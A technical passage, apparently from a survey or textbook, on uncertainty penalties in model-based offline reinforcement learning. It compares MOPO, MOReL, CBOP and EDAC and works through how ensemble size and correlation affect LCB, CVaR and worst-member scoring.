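The members disagree widely about the banner, which has no effect on the reward. On the ledge they differ by only 2 cm, but one of them predicts a fall. With λ = 1, a state penalty scores the banner route 10 − 28.3 = −18.3 and the ledge −10 − 0.8 = −10.8, so the robot takes the ledge. The LCB on returns scores the banner route 10 and the ledge −50, so the robot correctly takes the banner route. The average return without a penalty also favors the banner route, 10 to −10.

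The state penalty also depends on units. With angles in radians and distances in metres, the two standard deviations become 0.49 and 0.008, and the robot switches to the banner route. Putting every quantity on a common scale removes this dependence, but the banner's angle then counts as much as the distance from the edge.

The state penalty still has some merit. If the members disagree about the banner because the recorded data contain no hall like this one, their agreement on a return of 10 may be luck. A return penalty treats a plan as certain whenever the predicted returns match, even if each member predicts a different position for the robot.

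### MOPO's guarantee and MOPO's penalty

MOPO (Model-based Offline Policy Optimization) is an offline method with a state penalty. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, derived it from a lower bound on the return that a policy will earn in the real environment. The argument goes as follows:

1. Imagine running a policy in the world model for j steps and then in the real environment for the rest. With j = 0, the policy earns its true return. As j grows without limit, it earns the return that the model predicts.
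2. Raising j by one changes a single transition, which now comes from the model. The expected return changes by the discounted difference in value between the model's next state and the real one. A state's value is the return that the policy would really earn from there onwards.
3. The sum of these one-step differences is the whole gap between predicted and true return.
4. Nobody knows the true values, so the proof replaces each difference with an upper limit, a constant c times the distance between the predicted and the true distribution of next states.
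5. Let u be a number that is never smaller than that distance, let γ be the discount factor, and set λ = γc. If the agent earns r − λu at each step instead of r, its predicted return cannot exceed its true return.

The exact gap consists of errors in value, which are errors about returns. States come in only when the proof replaces those errors with distances, which makes the bound much looser.

Yu and colleagues give two ways to choose c. The first assumes only that rewards have a maximum size, and sets c to that maximum divided by 1 − γ. With rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.99, c is 100 and λ is 99, so the penalty for a single completely wrong prediction is about as large as the highest return the agent could ever get. The second assumes that value changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance, which Yu and colleagues note is generally impossible to verify, and uses that amount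 as c. On the ledge, value falls by 100 within 2 cm, so c must be at least 50 per centimetre, and that rate also applies to every centimetre of error in the middle of the hall.

The bound implies that the trained policy's true return is at least any other policy's true return minus twice that other policy's total penalty. A policy's total penalty is the discounted sum of λu along its simulated rollouts. If the policy that collected the data has a true return of 100 and a total penalty of 3, the trained policy's true return is at least 94. The total penalty should be small for the data-collecting policy because the model learned from the states it visited.

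All of this requires u to be an upper limit on the model's error, and MOPO's practical penalty is not one. MOPO uses the largest standard deviation that any member predicts for the next state. This does not measure disagreement, because five members could predict five different states and incur almost no penalty if each predicted a small standard deviation. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the estimator "lacks theoretical guarantees" and defend it by its results. They also chose λ by trial, mostly between 1 and 5, and kept whichever value gave the best final performance, which an agent confined to recorded data cannot do.

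The choice is surprising because Chua and colleagues found that the learned variance can take any value in unfamiliar states. Abbas, Sokota and colleagues (2020) partly defend it in *Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity*, where they show that learned variance and ensemble disagreement detect different kinds of mistake. They fitted networks of three sizes to 5,000 points from a wavy curve. When a network was too small to follow the curve, the learned variance showed where the errors lay, but ensemble disagreement did not.

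Yu and colleagues compared several penalties on four tasks. Two used "mixed" datasets, which hold everything recorded while a policy trained up to a set standard. The other two required behaviour that the data did not contain. A half-cheetah had to jump using only data from running, and a four-legged "ant" had to run at 30 degrees to the direction in its data. The table gives average returns.

| Penalty | Half-cheetah, mixed | Walker, mixed | Half-cheetah jump | Ant at an angle |
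|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest learned standard deviation (MOPO) | 6,406 | 1,916 | 4,017 | 2,531 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 6,449 | 1,924 | 3,577 | 2,256 |
| None | 6,409 | 1,421 | −981 | 19 |
| True error of the predicted state | 6,984 | not available | 3,819 | not available |

In the two tasks that required new behaviour, the agent failed without a penalty. On the mixed half-cheetah data, the penalty did not change the average result but reduced the standard deviation across runs from 429 to 35. Penalties based on disagreement and on learned standard deviation did about equally well on the mixed data, but disagreement scored somewhat lower on the harder tasks.

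State error is only a proxy for lost return, even when it is measured perfectly. The penalty in the last row of the table equals the exact error of the predicted state, which no real agent could compute. It gained 9 per cent on one task and nothing on the other.

### MOReL ends the rollout

MOReL, which appeared at about the same time as MOPO, stops the simulation instead of deducting a penalty from the reward. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) describes both its theory and its code. In theory, once the model's error exceeds a threshold, the simulated agent enters an absorbing state with a negative reward, which it can never leave. The true error is unknown, so MOReL instead uses the largest distance between any two ensemble members' predictions of the next state.

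Suppose a plan earns 1 at each of ten steps, and the ensemble members disagree by 6 at the fourth step and by 0.1 at the others. Deducting the disagreement at each step, with λ = 1, leaves 10 − 6 − 0.9 = 3.1. If the rollout instead halts when disagreement exceeds 5, with a penalty of 50, the plan earns 3 and then loses 50, for a total of −47. Yu and colleagues see an advantage in the per-step deduction, since a policy can take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states. Halting makes it much harder for a policy to gain from a long run of wrong predictions, because nothing after the threshold is crossed can add to the score.

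MOReL's theory shows that a policy trained this way does better than one that only imitates the recorded behaviour. Its benchmark scores are limited evidence about the absorbing state, because Lu and colleagues could not find that state in the published code. The code also differed from the paper in the size of the halting penalty and in how it calculated the threshold, and it set a minimum rollout length of four steps that the paper did not mention. Lu and colleagues could not tell whether MOReL outscored MOPO because of its form of pessimism or despite it.

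### How well state penalties track the model's errors

In 2021, Lu and colleagues compared six penalties under the same conditions. Later methods have scored higher, but few comparisons have isolated the penalty as carefully.

They ran two tests. In the transfer test, they trained ensembles on one D4RL dataset and measured the errors on other datasets for the same robot. In the exploitation test, which was closer to the real problem, they trained policies inside the world model without a penalty, picked the five whose returns the model overestimated most, and recorded their simulated rollouts. They then loaded each simulated state and action into the true simulator to see what should have happened next.

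The table gives the rank correlation between each penalty and the true squared error. A value of 1 means the penalty ranks all the predictions correctly by error, and 0 means it does not help rank them.

| Penalty | What it measures | Transfer: half-cheetah | Transfer: hopper | Exploitation: half-cheetah | Exploitation: hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum aleatoric (MOPO) | Largest standard deviation that any member predicts | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
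| Maximum pairwise difference (MOReL) | Largest distance between two members' mean predictions | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | Spread of all the members' predictions pooled, including the noise each predicts | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Ensemble variance | The square of that spread | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Log-likelihood variance | How much the members differ on the log-probability of a next state sampled from one of them | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
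| Leave-one-out divergence | How far one member's predicted distribution lies from that of the others combined | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.22 |

Four of the penalties performed similarly, with the two ensemble measures slightly ahead. The other two, which rely on the fine detail of each member's predicted distribution, were close to useless on the half-cheetah. Even the four better penalties lost about 0.2 there when the data came from exploitative policies, so they are least reliable where the planner needs them.

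#### Adding members changes the penalty

Adding a member to the ensemble can raise a maximum over members but never lower it. For independent, normally distributed predictions of a single quantity, the expected gap between the highest and the lowest is 2.3 standard deviations with five members and 3.1 with ten, so a λ chosen for five members makes the penalty about a third too strong for ten. Lu and colleagues found that both maximum-based penalties changed far more with ensemble size than the ensemble standard deviation and variance did. The best ensemble size varied with the robot, the data and the penalty, and adding members sometimes improved the ranking of errors and sometimes made it worse.

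#### Errors come in spikes

Averaged over 30,000 simulated rollouts, the model's error rose with the number of steps. In single rollouts, however, the error jumped at particular steps and often fell back to a low level afterwards. This is a reason not to end a rollout at the first sign of error, and Lu and colleagues suggest penalising the inaccurate steps and letting the simulation continue.

A penalty must then pick out the spikes. Lu and colleagues counted the worst 10, 5 and 1 per cent of errors as spikes and tested how well each penalty detected them. The ensemble standard deviation was higher for a randomly chosen spike than for an ordinary step about 90 per cent of the time, and 93 per cent of the time for the worst 1 per cent of errors. But spikes that large are so rare that roughly three in four of the steps it flagged were false alarms (the average precision was 0.25).

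The same penalties were worse at detecting distance from the training data. For the most distant 10 per cent of steps, the figure falls from 90 per cent to 79. Lu and colleagues found wrong predictions for some steps close to the data and accurate predictions for some steps far from it. A state penalty therefore measures the model's error more than distance from the data. This is mostly an advantage, because an agent can use the model far from the data where its predictions are accurate.

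#### Standard deviation or variance?

Squaring the standard deviation keeps the penalties in the same order but gives large disagreements a greater share of the total. Suppose the members' predictions have a standard deviation of 1 at nine steps and 10 at a tenth. The tenth step contributes just over half of the summed standard deviations (10 of 19) but 92 per cent of the summed variances (100 of 109).

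Whether the variance or the standard deviation worked better as a penalty depended on the robot. On the hopper, the standard deviation achieved high performance in tuning experiments, but the variance never did. On the half-cheetah, the variance brought larger gains. Lu and colleagues conclude that the shape of a penalty may matter as much as its accuracy. They don't explain why the two robots differ, so a designer working with another robot has to try both.

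#### The tuned settings

Lu and colleagues used an automatic search to choose the penalty, its weight λ, the number of ensemble members and the horizon for each of 12 datasets covering three robots. The search chose 6 to 13 members, horizons of 5 to 47 steps and values of λ from 0.21 to 39. MOPO had used seven members for the penalty and horizons of 1 or 5 steps. The average score rose from 34.2 for MOPO in the same code to 65.2, with a statistically significant gain on 9 of the 12 datasets. This was similar to MOReL's published 64.4, which came from a later version of the data with better hopper recordings. The search chose one of the two ensemble measures on nine datasets, MOPO's penalty on three and MOReL's on none.

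The search judged settings by testing policies in the true simulator, which an offline agent cannot do, and it took about 200 GPU hours per dataset. In a second experiment, more relevant to practice, Lu and colleagues fixed the horizon at 20 steps, used ten members and the ensemble standard deviation throughout, and let an automatic procedure adjust λ during training. This scored 49.0, 43 per cent above MOPO, even though MOPO's settings came from a separate search for each dataset. So about half of the gain remains without tuning to the individual task.

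The gains also shrank on harder problems. When a simulated hand had to twirl a pen or use a hammer, the tuned agent beat MOPO on all six datasets, but CQL, a pessimistic method without a world model, beat the tuned agent on five of them.

### A penalty on returns

Conservative Bayesian Model-Based Value Expansion (CBOP) lets each member finish its own rollout. Jeong, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Bayesian Model-Based Value Expansion for Offline Policy Optimization*, built it for offline policy training. It combines K world models with M value networks, which estimate the values of states. For each recorded transition, the algorithm does the following:

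1. It places K simulated copies of the agent in the state that followed the transition, one for each world model.
2. Each model moves its own copy forward for H steps while the policy chooses the actions. No copy ever switches models.
3. At every step, the value networks estimate the return still to come. Adding the rewards collected so far gives K × M estimates of the total return for each rollout length from 0 to H.
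4. The algorithm calculates the mean and variance of the estimates for each length.
5. It averages the H + 1 means, weighting each by one divided by its variance, so that lengths with consistent estimates count for more.
6. It subtracts λ times the standard deviation of this combined estimate. The result is an LCB on the return, and the value networks learn to predict it.

The variance in step 4 has two sources. Suppose that two world models and two value networks give four estimates for one rollout length. The first model's rollout leads to totals of 9 and 11, and the second model's to 13 and 15. Within each rollout, the two value networks differ from their mean by 1, which gives a variance of 1. The rollouts' means are 10 and 14, and their variance is 4. The variance of all four estimates is 5, the sum of the two parts:

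total variance = average variance within a model's rollout + variance between the models' means

The part within rollouts reflects disagreement among the value networks. The part between them reflects disagreement among the world models, measured in units of return. If the world models predict different movements for a swinging banner, that difference adds nothing to either part unless it changes a reward or an estimated value.

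Step 5 adjusts how much the agent relies on simulation. If a short rollout gives a mean of 10 with a variance of 4, and a longer one gives 13 with a variance of 1, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8 and the combined estimate is 12.4. The combined variance is 0.8, so with λ = 1 the score is 11.5. Early in training, when the value networks are poor, long rollouts get most of the weight. As the networks improve, the weight shifts to shorter ones.

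The formula for the combined variance treats the estimates for different lengths as independent given the true value, although they are dependent because they share the same simulated rewards. With eleven lengths of equal variance, the formula divides the standard deviation by √11, or about 3.3, even if all eleven estimates contain the same mistake. λ has to compensate for this, so the subtraction is better read as an adjustable penalty than as a true confidence limit.

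The subtraction is clearly needed, though. Jeong and colleagues found that STEVE, an earlier algorithm that uses the same weighted average without the subtraction, failed to learn a useful policy on 11 of 18 D4RL datasets. On three hopper tests, CBOP's predicted values were below the policy's actual returns in every sampled state. CBOP also beat a version that replaced the LCB with a low quantile of the sampled returns on every task they tried. That version also dropped the weighting, so the result does not show that an LCB is better than a quantile.

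CBOP's developers report that it had the highest score on 11 of the 18 datasets. On the 12 with MOPO scores, its average was 116 per cent higher than MOPO's. Most of this lead reflects a weak baseline, MOPO's original 2020 scores. Lu and colleagues reached an average of 65.2 on those 12 datasets by tuning state penalties. CBOP's average of 79.3 is only about 22 per cent above that, if the versions of the data are comparable.

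Other differences between CBOP and MOPO may explain most of the remaining gap. CBOP uses its model to improve value estimates for recorded transitions, whereas MOPO trains on simulated ones, and CBOP has an ensemble of value networks. The planner EfficientTDMPC also penalises disagreement about returns, so the idea applies to planning as well as policy training. Settling the question would require replacing a penalty on disagreement about states with one on disagreement about returns, and changing nothing else.

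### When disagreement is a poor guide to danger

Lu and colleagues asked whether disagreement reveals the model's errors, but a robot's owner may care more about whether it reveals danger. Wang tested this in *Learning from World Feedback*, a July 2026 workshop paper, using a simulated robot that had to reach a goal in a 10-metre square arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. The robot could observe only part of its surroundings, using a 32-beam lidar (a laser distance sensor) with a range of 5 metres.

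At each decision, the planner compared 50 candidate ten-step plans. It scored them by the predicted final distance to the goal, a small penalty for large actions, and λ times a risk term. In one version, the risk term was disagreement about the predicted states, averaged over the ten steps. For the ensemble, this was the spread of three members' predictions. For single networks, Wang approximated this spread by running the network 20 times with random units switched off.

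Three other risk terms used information about obstacles: the shortest distance to an obstacle along the plan, the time until the robot came too close to one, and a small network trained on past collisions. The table gives the percentage of 200 episodes that ended in a collision.

| Risk term | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement about states | 26 | 30 | 34 |
| Learned collision predictor | 26 | 16 | 14 |
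| Time to collision | 26 | 12 | 11 |
| Shortest distance to an obstacle | 26 | 4 | 1 |

Collisions increased with the weight on disagreement. Wang does not state which world model produced these figures, and none of the four models in the paper's main comparison has a collision rate of 26 per cent. Their rates range from 12 per cent to 38 per cent, with the three-member ensemble highest.

#### How firm is the increase?

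The rise from 26 to 34 per cent means 68 collisions instead of 52. If the penalty had no effect and the two sets of 200 episodes were independent, a difference at least this large would occur about 8 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the change runs from a decrease of 1 percentage point to an increase of 17.

Wang used the same starting positions, goals and obstacles in every setting, so the episodes were not independent. This can make the evidence stronger, depending on how many episodes changed their outcome in each direction. If the penalty caused 16 new collisions and prevented none, the increase is almost certainly not due to chance. If it caused 40 and prevented 24, the increase is just significant at the usual 5 per cent level. If more than about 66 outcomes changed, the same net increase is not significant. Wang reports a paired test comparing disagreement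 with the learned collision predictor, in which disagreement does clearly worse, but does not test the difference between 34 and 26 per cent or report how many outcomes changed.

The harm is therefore plausible but unproven. The lack of benefit is better supported, since even the independent calculation allows a reduction of only about one percentage point.

#### Why disagreement did not help

Wang compared disagreement with the true closeness of obstacles in about 50,000 states and found a correlation of 0.108. The correlation was 0.04 in open space, 0.21 near fixed obstacles and −0.06 near moving ones. Wang argues that it is low because an obstacle is predictable once the robot has observed it, so the ensemble members agree near obstacles and disagree in open areas where data are sparse. A planner that avoids disagreement then prefers predictable routes, some of which run through narrow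 gaps.

This account explains a weak correlation better than it explains an increase in collisions. A correlation of −0.06 accounts for less than half a per cent of the variation, and disagreement predicted actual collisions slightly better than chance. The regional figures also need care, because Wang defines closeness as minus the distance to the nearest obstacle, a value that is never positive, but then selects states where it exceeds 0.8.

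Lu and colleagues measured something else, so their figures of 0.6 to 0.8 do not contradict the low correlation. A model can accurately predict that the robot is about to hit a wall. More accurate state predictions also did little to improve planning in Wang's arena, where three single models with squared prediction errors from 0.72 to 1.47 earned equivalent rewards, within a margin of about a quarter of the typical range.

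Wang limits the claim to partially observed environments where costs change abruptly, as at the surface of an obstacle. Wang expects uncertainty penalties to give more sensible results when the agent observes everything and the dynamics are smooth. The robots in the MOPO and CBOP experiments are much closer to that case. Wang did not test robots that navigate by camera, and the two distance-based risk terms need sensors suited to the task.

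The planner's objective was a further limit. With λ at 0, it doesn't include collisions, so only disagreement could keep the robot away from obstacles. The other three risk terms did account for collisions. A return penalty would probably have failed here too, because the members could only have disagreed about the final distance to the goal. If the predicted return had included the 5 points that the environment deducts for a collision, the average alone would have lowered the score of plans that all the members expected to end in a collision. A return penalty would then have added a deduction for plans that only some members expected to end that way. Wang did not run that version.

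## How do the rules behave with only a few members?

Retraining the same ensemble from new random starts would change its predictions for a plan, and therefore the plan's score. PETS used 5 members and Lu and colleagues' search chose 6 to 13, few enough for luck to matter.

If we could train an unlimited number of members for one task, their predicted returns for a given plan would have some mean μ and standard deviation σ. A real ensemble of five is then five draws from that population, and its mean m and standard deviation s estimate μ and σ. Unless stated otherwise, the calculations below assume that the draws are independent and normally distributed, which makes real ensembles look better than they are.

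### How much luck is in a score

The table shows each rule's average score, measured from μ in units of σ. The last column shows how much the score varies from one five-member ensemble to the next.

| Rule | 5 members | 10 members | 100 members | Standard deviation of the score, 5 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| LCB (λ = 1) | −0.84 | −0.92 | −0.99 | 0.54 |
| CVaR (α = 0.4) | −0.83 | −0.89 | −0.96 | 0.55 |
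| Worst member | −1.16 | −1.54 | −2.51 | 0.67 |

The worst-member score is the noisiest because it depends on a single prediction. Its noise of 0.67 agrees with a formula for the extremes of normal samples in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*.

The LCB is steadier, but its penalty is still a rough estimate. With five members, s averages 0.84σ and typically differs from that average by about 36 per cent. In 95 per cent of ensembles, s lies between 0.31σ and 1.49σ, so two equally uncertain plans can receive penalties that differ almost fivefold. The variance penalty is even less reliable, because squaring s roughly doubles its relative error, to 71 per cent.

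A search makes this worse by favouring plans on which the members happen to agree. The earlier example, with one familiar plan worth 100 and 100 unfamiliar plans worth 80, shows how much protection is left. Each member's error on an unfamiliar plan again has a standard deviation of 20. In the next table, the second column gives the chance that a five-member ensemble picks one of the unfamiliar plans. The third column covers a choice between the familiar plan and a single unfamiliar plan that is really worth 120.

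| Rule | Picks a plan worth 80 | Picks the plan worth 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 72% | 99% |
| Variance penalty (λ = 0.0525) | 9% | 63% |
| CVaR (α = 0.4) | 2.3% | 63% |
| LCB (λ = 1) | 2.0% | 62% |
| Worst member | 1.0% | 42% |

Five members are enough to prevent most of the mistakes caused by averaging, but every pessimistic rule often rejects the better plan. Although its λ gives the variance penalty the same average deduction as the LCB, it accepts four times as many bad plans. When the members agree by chance, s is small and s² is smaller still, so the penalty nearly disappears in exactly the cases that a search finds.

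### Adding members makes the worst-member rule stricter

As members are added, the mean, the LCB and CVaR approach fixed values. The worst-member score keeps falling, because a new member can lower the minimum but cannot raise it. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the exact integral for the figures of 1.16, 1.54 and 2.51 standard deviations.

An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, use a close approximation to express the minimum as a kind of LCB. In the notation used here, it is

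expected minimum ≈ μ − Φ⁻¹[(K − π/8) / (K − π/4 + 1)] × σ

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The multiplier does the work of λ, and the designer sets it by choosing K. Going from five members to ten raises it by about a third, and going to 100 more than doubles it. A designer who adds members only to get better estimates therefore also gets a more timid planner. With the unfamiliar plan worth 120, the worst-member rule picks it 42 per cent of the time with five members, 18 per cent with ten and practically never with 100. The LCB with λ = 1 picks it 62 per cent of the time with five members and 52 per cent with 100.

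CVaR allows a larger ensemble without this side effect. With α = 0.2 and five members, it is the same as the worst-member rule, and its average score is 1.16 standard deviations below μ. With ten members it averages the lowest two predictions, and with 100 the lowest twenty, but the average score drops only to 1.27 and 1.39 standard deviations below μ, respectively.

Predictions need not follow a normal distribution, so a limit that does not assume one is useful. *Maxmin Q-learning* (Lan, Pan and colleagues, 2020) quotes a standard result for K independent draws from any continuous distribution with a finite variance. On average, the minimum is at most (K − 1)/√(2K − 1) standard deviations below μ. The table compares this limit with results for two particular distributions.

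| Members | Uniform | Normal | Limit for any distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 1.15 | 1.16 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1.42 | 1.54 | 2.06 |
| 20 | 1.57 | 1.87 | 3.04 |
| 100 | 1.70 | 2.51 | 7.02 |

The shape of the distribution hardly affects the average minimum with five members, but affects it greatly with 100. The strictness of the worst-member rule in a large ensemble therefore depends on rare predictions that nobody has good information about.

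#### The number of candidate plans

Scoring each plan by its worst member lowers the scores, but choosing the plan with the highest score pushes the winning score back up. Lan and colleagues calculated the net effect for Q-learning, a method that learns the value of each action. Their formula also applies to a planner choosing among M equally good plans. It assumes that each member's error is equally likely to fall anywhere between −τ and τ. The table sets τ at 10 points and shows how far, on average, the winning plan's score lies above or below its true return.

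| Candidate plans | 1 member | 5 members | 10 members | 100 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +8.2 | −1.5 | −5.0 | −9.4 |
| 50 | +9.6 | +1.6 | −2.9 | −9.1 |
| 500 | +10.0 | +4.7 | −0.2 | −8.7 |

If an agent scores each plan by the lowest of five members' predictions and picks the highest-scoring plan, that plan's score is slightly too low with ten candidates and 4.7 points too high with 500. The lowest of five predictions is therefore not necessarily a cautious estimate for the plan that the agent carries out. The overestimate is smaller for real plans because they resemble one another, so 500 of them act like a smaller number of independent candidates.

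### When is an LCB stricter than the worst member?

The expected minimum is a statement about many ensembles. For a single row of predictions there is an exact limit, known as Samuelson's inequality. It says that no value lies more than √(K − 1) standard deviations from the mean, and the proof is short:

1. Let d be the distance of the lowest prediction below the mean. The distances above and below the mean must balance, so the other K − 1 predictions lie a net total of d above it.
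2. The squared distances of those K − 1 predictions add up to the least when each lies the same distance, d/(K − 1), above the mean. Their sum is then d²/(K − 1).
3. The squared distances of all K predictions therefore add up to at least d² + d²/(K − 1), which equals d²K/(K − 1).
4. By definition, that sum is Ks². So d² is at most (K − 1)s², and d is at most s√(K − 1).

With five members, the lowest prediction is never below m − 2s, so an LCB with λ of 2 or more is never above the worst member's prediction. Plan C in the earlier comparison of four plans reaches this limit. Its predictions are 15, 15, 15, 15 and 0, and the lowest is exactly 2 standard deviations below the mean. In software that divides by K − 1 to calculate the standard deviation, the threshold for λ is 1.79 instead of 2.

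The LCB cannot fall below the lowest prediction when λ is at or below the monotonicity limit (0.5 for five members), because none of its weights are negative. Between 0.5 and 2, either rule can be stricter. With λ = 1, for example, the LCB is stricter on plan D (8.4 against 12), while the worst-member rule is stricter on plan C (0 against 6). For normally distributed predictions from five members, the two rules are equally strict on average when λ is about 1.4.

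The range widens as the ensemble grows, and with 100 members it runs from 0.1 to 9.95. So a λ of 2 guarantees more caution than the worst-member rule in an ensemble of five, but is usually less cautious than that rule in an ensemble of 100.

### CVaR and the number of models

CVaR over member averages becomes the worst-member rule at α = 1/K, so lowering α further changes nothing. The table shows how far below μ the score lies, in units of σ.

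| α | Very large ensemble | Five members, on average | Members needed before the tail holds one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.40 | 1.16 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1.16 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 2.06 | 1.16 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1.16 | 100 |

An engineer who sets α to 0.01 for a safety-critical robot with five members gets the same choices as with α = 0.2.

Pooling individual rollouts only partly solves the problem of having few members. The worst 1 per cent of 10,000 rollouts contains 100 rollouts, but all 10,000 come from the same five models. Suppose the members' average returns have a standard deviation of 10, and single rollouts within a member have a standard deviation of 20. With K members and n rollouts per member, the variance of the overall average is 10²/K + 20²/(Kn). Adding rollouts per member shrinks only the second term.

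| Members | Rollouts per member | Total rollouts | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 6.3 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 4.5 |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 1.5 |

The first row uses the PETS settings of five members and 20 particles. Spreading the same 20 rollouts over 20 members would give a better estimate. With five members, going from 1,000 rollouts to 10,000 barely improves the estimate.

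The limit is more serious for the tail than for the average. The robot on the ledge earns 10 if it arrives and −90 if it falls. If one in ten of the members that training could produce predicts a fall on every rollout and the rest never do, the chance that none of five members predicts the fall is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. In that case all 10,000 rollouts end safely, the members agree, and the mean, the LCB, the variance penalty, the worst member and CVaR all give the plan a score of 10.

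The opposite error, overstating the risk of a fall, is also common. In 33 per cent of five-member ensembles, exactly one member predicts the fall, so 2,000 of the 10,000 rollouts end in a fall, twice the proper share. CVaR with α = 0.1 then gives −90. More rollouts would not correct either error.

An engineer needs 29 members to bring the chance of including none from the worst tenth of possible members below 5 per cent, and 59 to do the same for the worst twentieth.

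### What a real confidence bound would require

The lower confidence bound (LCB) has a known chance of exceeding μ if the predictions are independent and normally distributed. With five members and λ = 1, that chance is about 6 per cent by Student's t distribution. It is close to the conventional 5 per cent only by coincidence. A 95 per cent limit on μ requires λ = 1.07 with five members, 0.61 with ten and 0.17 with 100, because the mean is estimated more precisely from more draws. Planners usually keep λ fixed as a measure of caution, whatever the ensemble size.

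The same LCB fails far more often on the ledge. The average over all possible members is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0, but the LCB is 10 in 59 per cent of ensembles.

In *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples*, Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller (2021) explain that a guaranteed bound on the mean requires some assumption about the distribution, and they assume that the values lie within a known range. They mention that practitioners commonly trust Student's method only above about 30 samples, but they give a skewed distribution for which even 80 are not enough. They cover upper bounds, and reversing the signs of the values gives lower ones.

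Suppose the engineer knows that every return lies between −90 and 10, and all five members predict 10. At the 95 per cent level, Hoeffding's inequality, the best-known limit of this kind, subtracts 55 per cent of the range from the average prediction, which gives −45. Phan and colleagues prove that one version of their limit is never looser than Hoeffding's at this level. When only two outcomes are possible, their limit matches a classical limit for proportions, which gives −35 here. This means that up to 45 per cent of possible members predicting a fall is consistent with all five predicting a safe crossing.

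A planner that used such limits would reject almost every plan, so designers reasonably treat λ as an adjustable setting. But the score then has no stated probability of error. Even a valid limit on μ would apply only to what the training procedure tends to predict, which can be wrong.

### Members that resemble one another

Independence is the least realistic assumption so far, because ensemble members normally share an architecture, a training method and most of their data. PETS trains its members on bootstrap samples, which overlap heavily because each contains about 63 per cent of the recorded transitions. Members that differ only in their random initial weights are trained on exactly the same data.

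If the errors of each pair of members have correlation ρ, averaging K members reduces error as much as averaging K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent members would.

| Correlation | 5 members | 10 members | 100 members | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

At a correlation of ρ = 0.5, a hundred members are about as informative as two independent ones. The members' disagreement also shrinks, to √(1 − ρ) times its size for independent members. The worst of five then lies 0.82 standard deviations below the average instead of 1.16, and the LCB's deduction shrinks by the same factor. Engineers cannot estimate ρ from this disagreement, because it does not include the error that all members share.

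#### An and colleagues' 500 networks

The largest early experiments on ensemble size used value networks, which predict the return that follows an action, without a world model. Soft Actor-Critic normally trains two such networks and uses the lower estimate. An and colleagues changed only the number of networks, from two to N, with N chosen to suit the task. On the 18 D4RL robot datasets where PMDB was later tested, the average score rose from 16.2 to 84.5. On the hopper's medium dataset, the score rose from 0.8 to 100.3, but that required 500 networks.

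This number is surprising under the normal formula, because going from 50 independent draws to 500 lowers the expected minimum only from 2.25 to 3.04 standard deviations below the mean. An and colleagues attributed the need for so many networks to their slopes being too similar. Training makes all the networks predict similar values near a recorded action, so how much they disagree about a slightly different action depends on how differently their predictions change in that direction.

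In an invented example, five networks all give a recorded action, a certain push with a leg, a value of 10. If the leg pushes harder, their predictions change by −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The lowest prediction is then 8, so the harder push looks worse. If the leg pushes further to the left, the predictions change by 2.9, 3, 3, 3 and 3.1. Because the networks extrapolate almost identically in this direction, the lowest prediction is 12.9, and the agent adopts an action that nobody has tried. Adding networks helps only once one of them happens to extrapolate differently.

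An and colleagues therefore added a training term that penalises networks for having similar slopes at the recorded actions. The resulting method, EDAC, is the one PMDB was compared with. Its average score was about the same as that of the plain minimum, but on the hopper it needed fewer than 50 networks instead of 200 to 500, so an ensemble can be much smaller if its members are more varied. EDAC's largest gain in score came on a small dataset of 25 human demonstrations of pen twirling, with 5,000 recorded steps in all, where it scored 52.1 and the plain minimum scored 9.5.

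EDAC also needed less memory than the 500-network ensemble, 1.8 gigabytes instead of 5.1. Training with two networks used 1.3 gigabytes and took about half as long as with 500. These networks are small and run in parallel on a graphics processor, but a planner with 500 world models would have to roll each one forward H steps for every candidate plan.

#### Independent training targets

Members can also become alike because they learn from one another's predictions. Each value network learns to match a target, which is the reward that followed an action plus the predicted value of the next state and action. In many methods, including EDAC, all the networks share one target, usually computed from the lowest or the LCB of their predictions. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) compared this with computing each network's target from its own prediction and applying the LCB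 only when the policy chooses an action.

They found that shared pessimistic targets can make the final estimate optimistic. Their proof, for infinitely wide networks, turns on the order of two operations:

- With independent targets, each network passes its own errors back from later actions to earlier ones, and the algorithm then measures the spread of the results. A spread cannot be negative, so the LCB always subtracts something.
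- With a shared target, the algorithm measures the spread first and passes the penalty itself back. The weights in that second step come from how the network generalises, and some can be negative.

Suppose the spread is 1 at one action and 3 at a related action that enters with a weight of −0.5. The passed-back penalty is then 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which raises the supposedly pessimistic score by 0.5. Ghasemipour and colleagues simulated 1,000 small random problems with linear models to check that this can happen outside the theory. After they excluded the runs in which learning could diverge, 221 of the remaining runs had at least one action that received a bonus instead of a penalty. A planner that sums per-step penalties along a simulated rollout avoids this fault because it adds each penalty with a positive weight.

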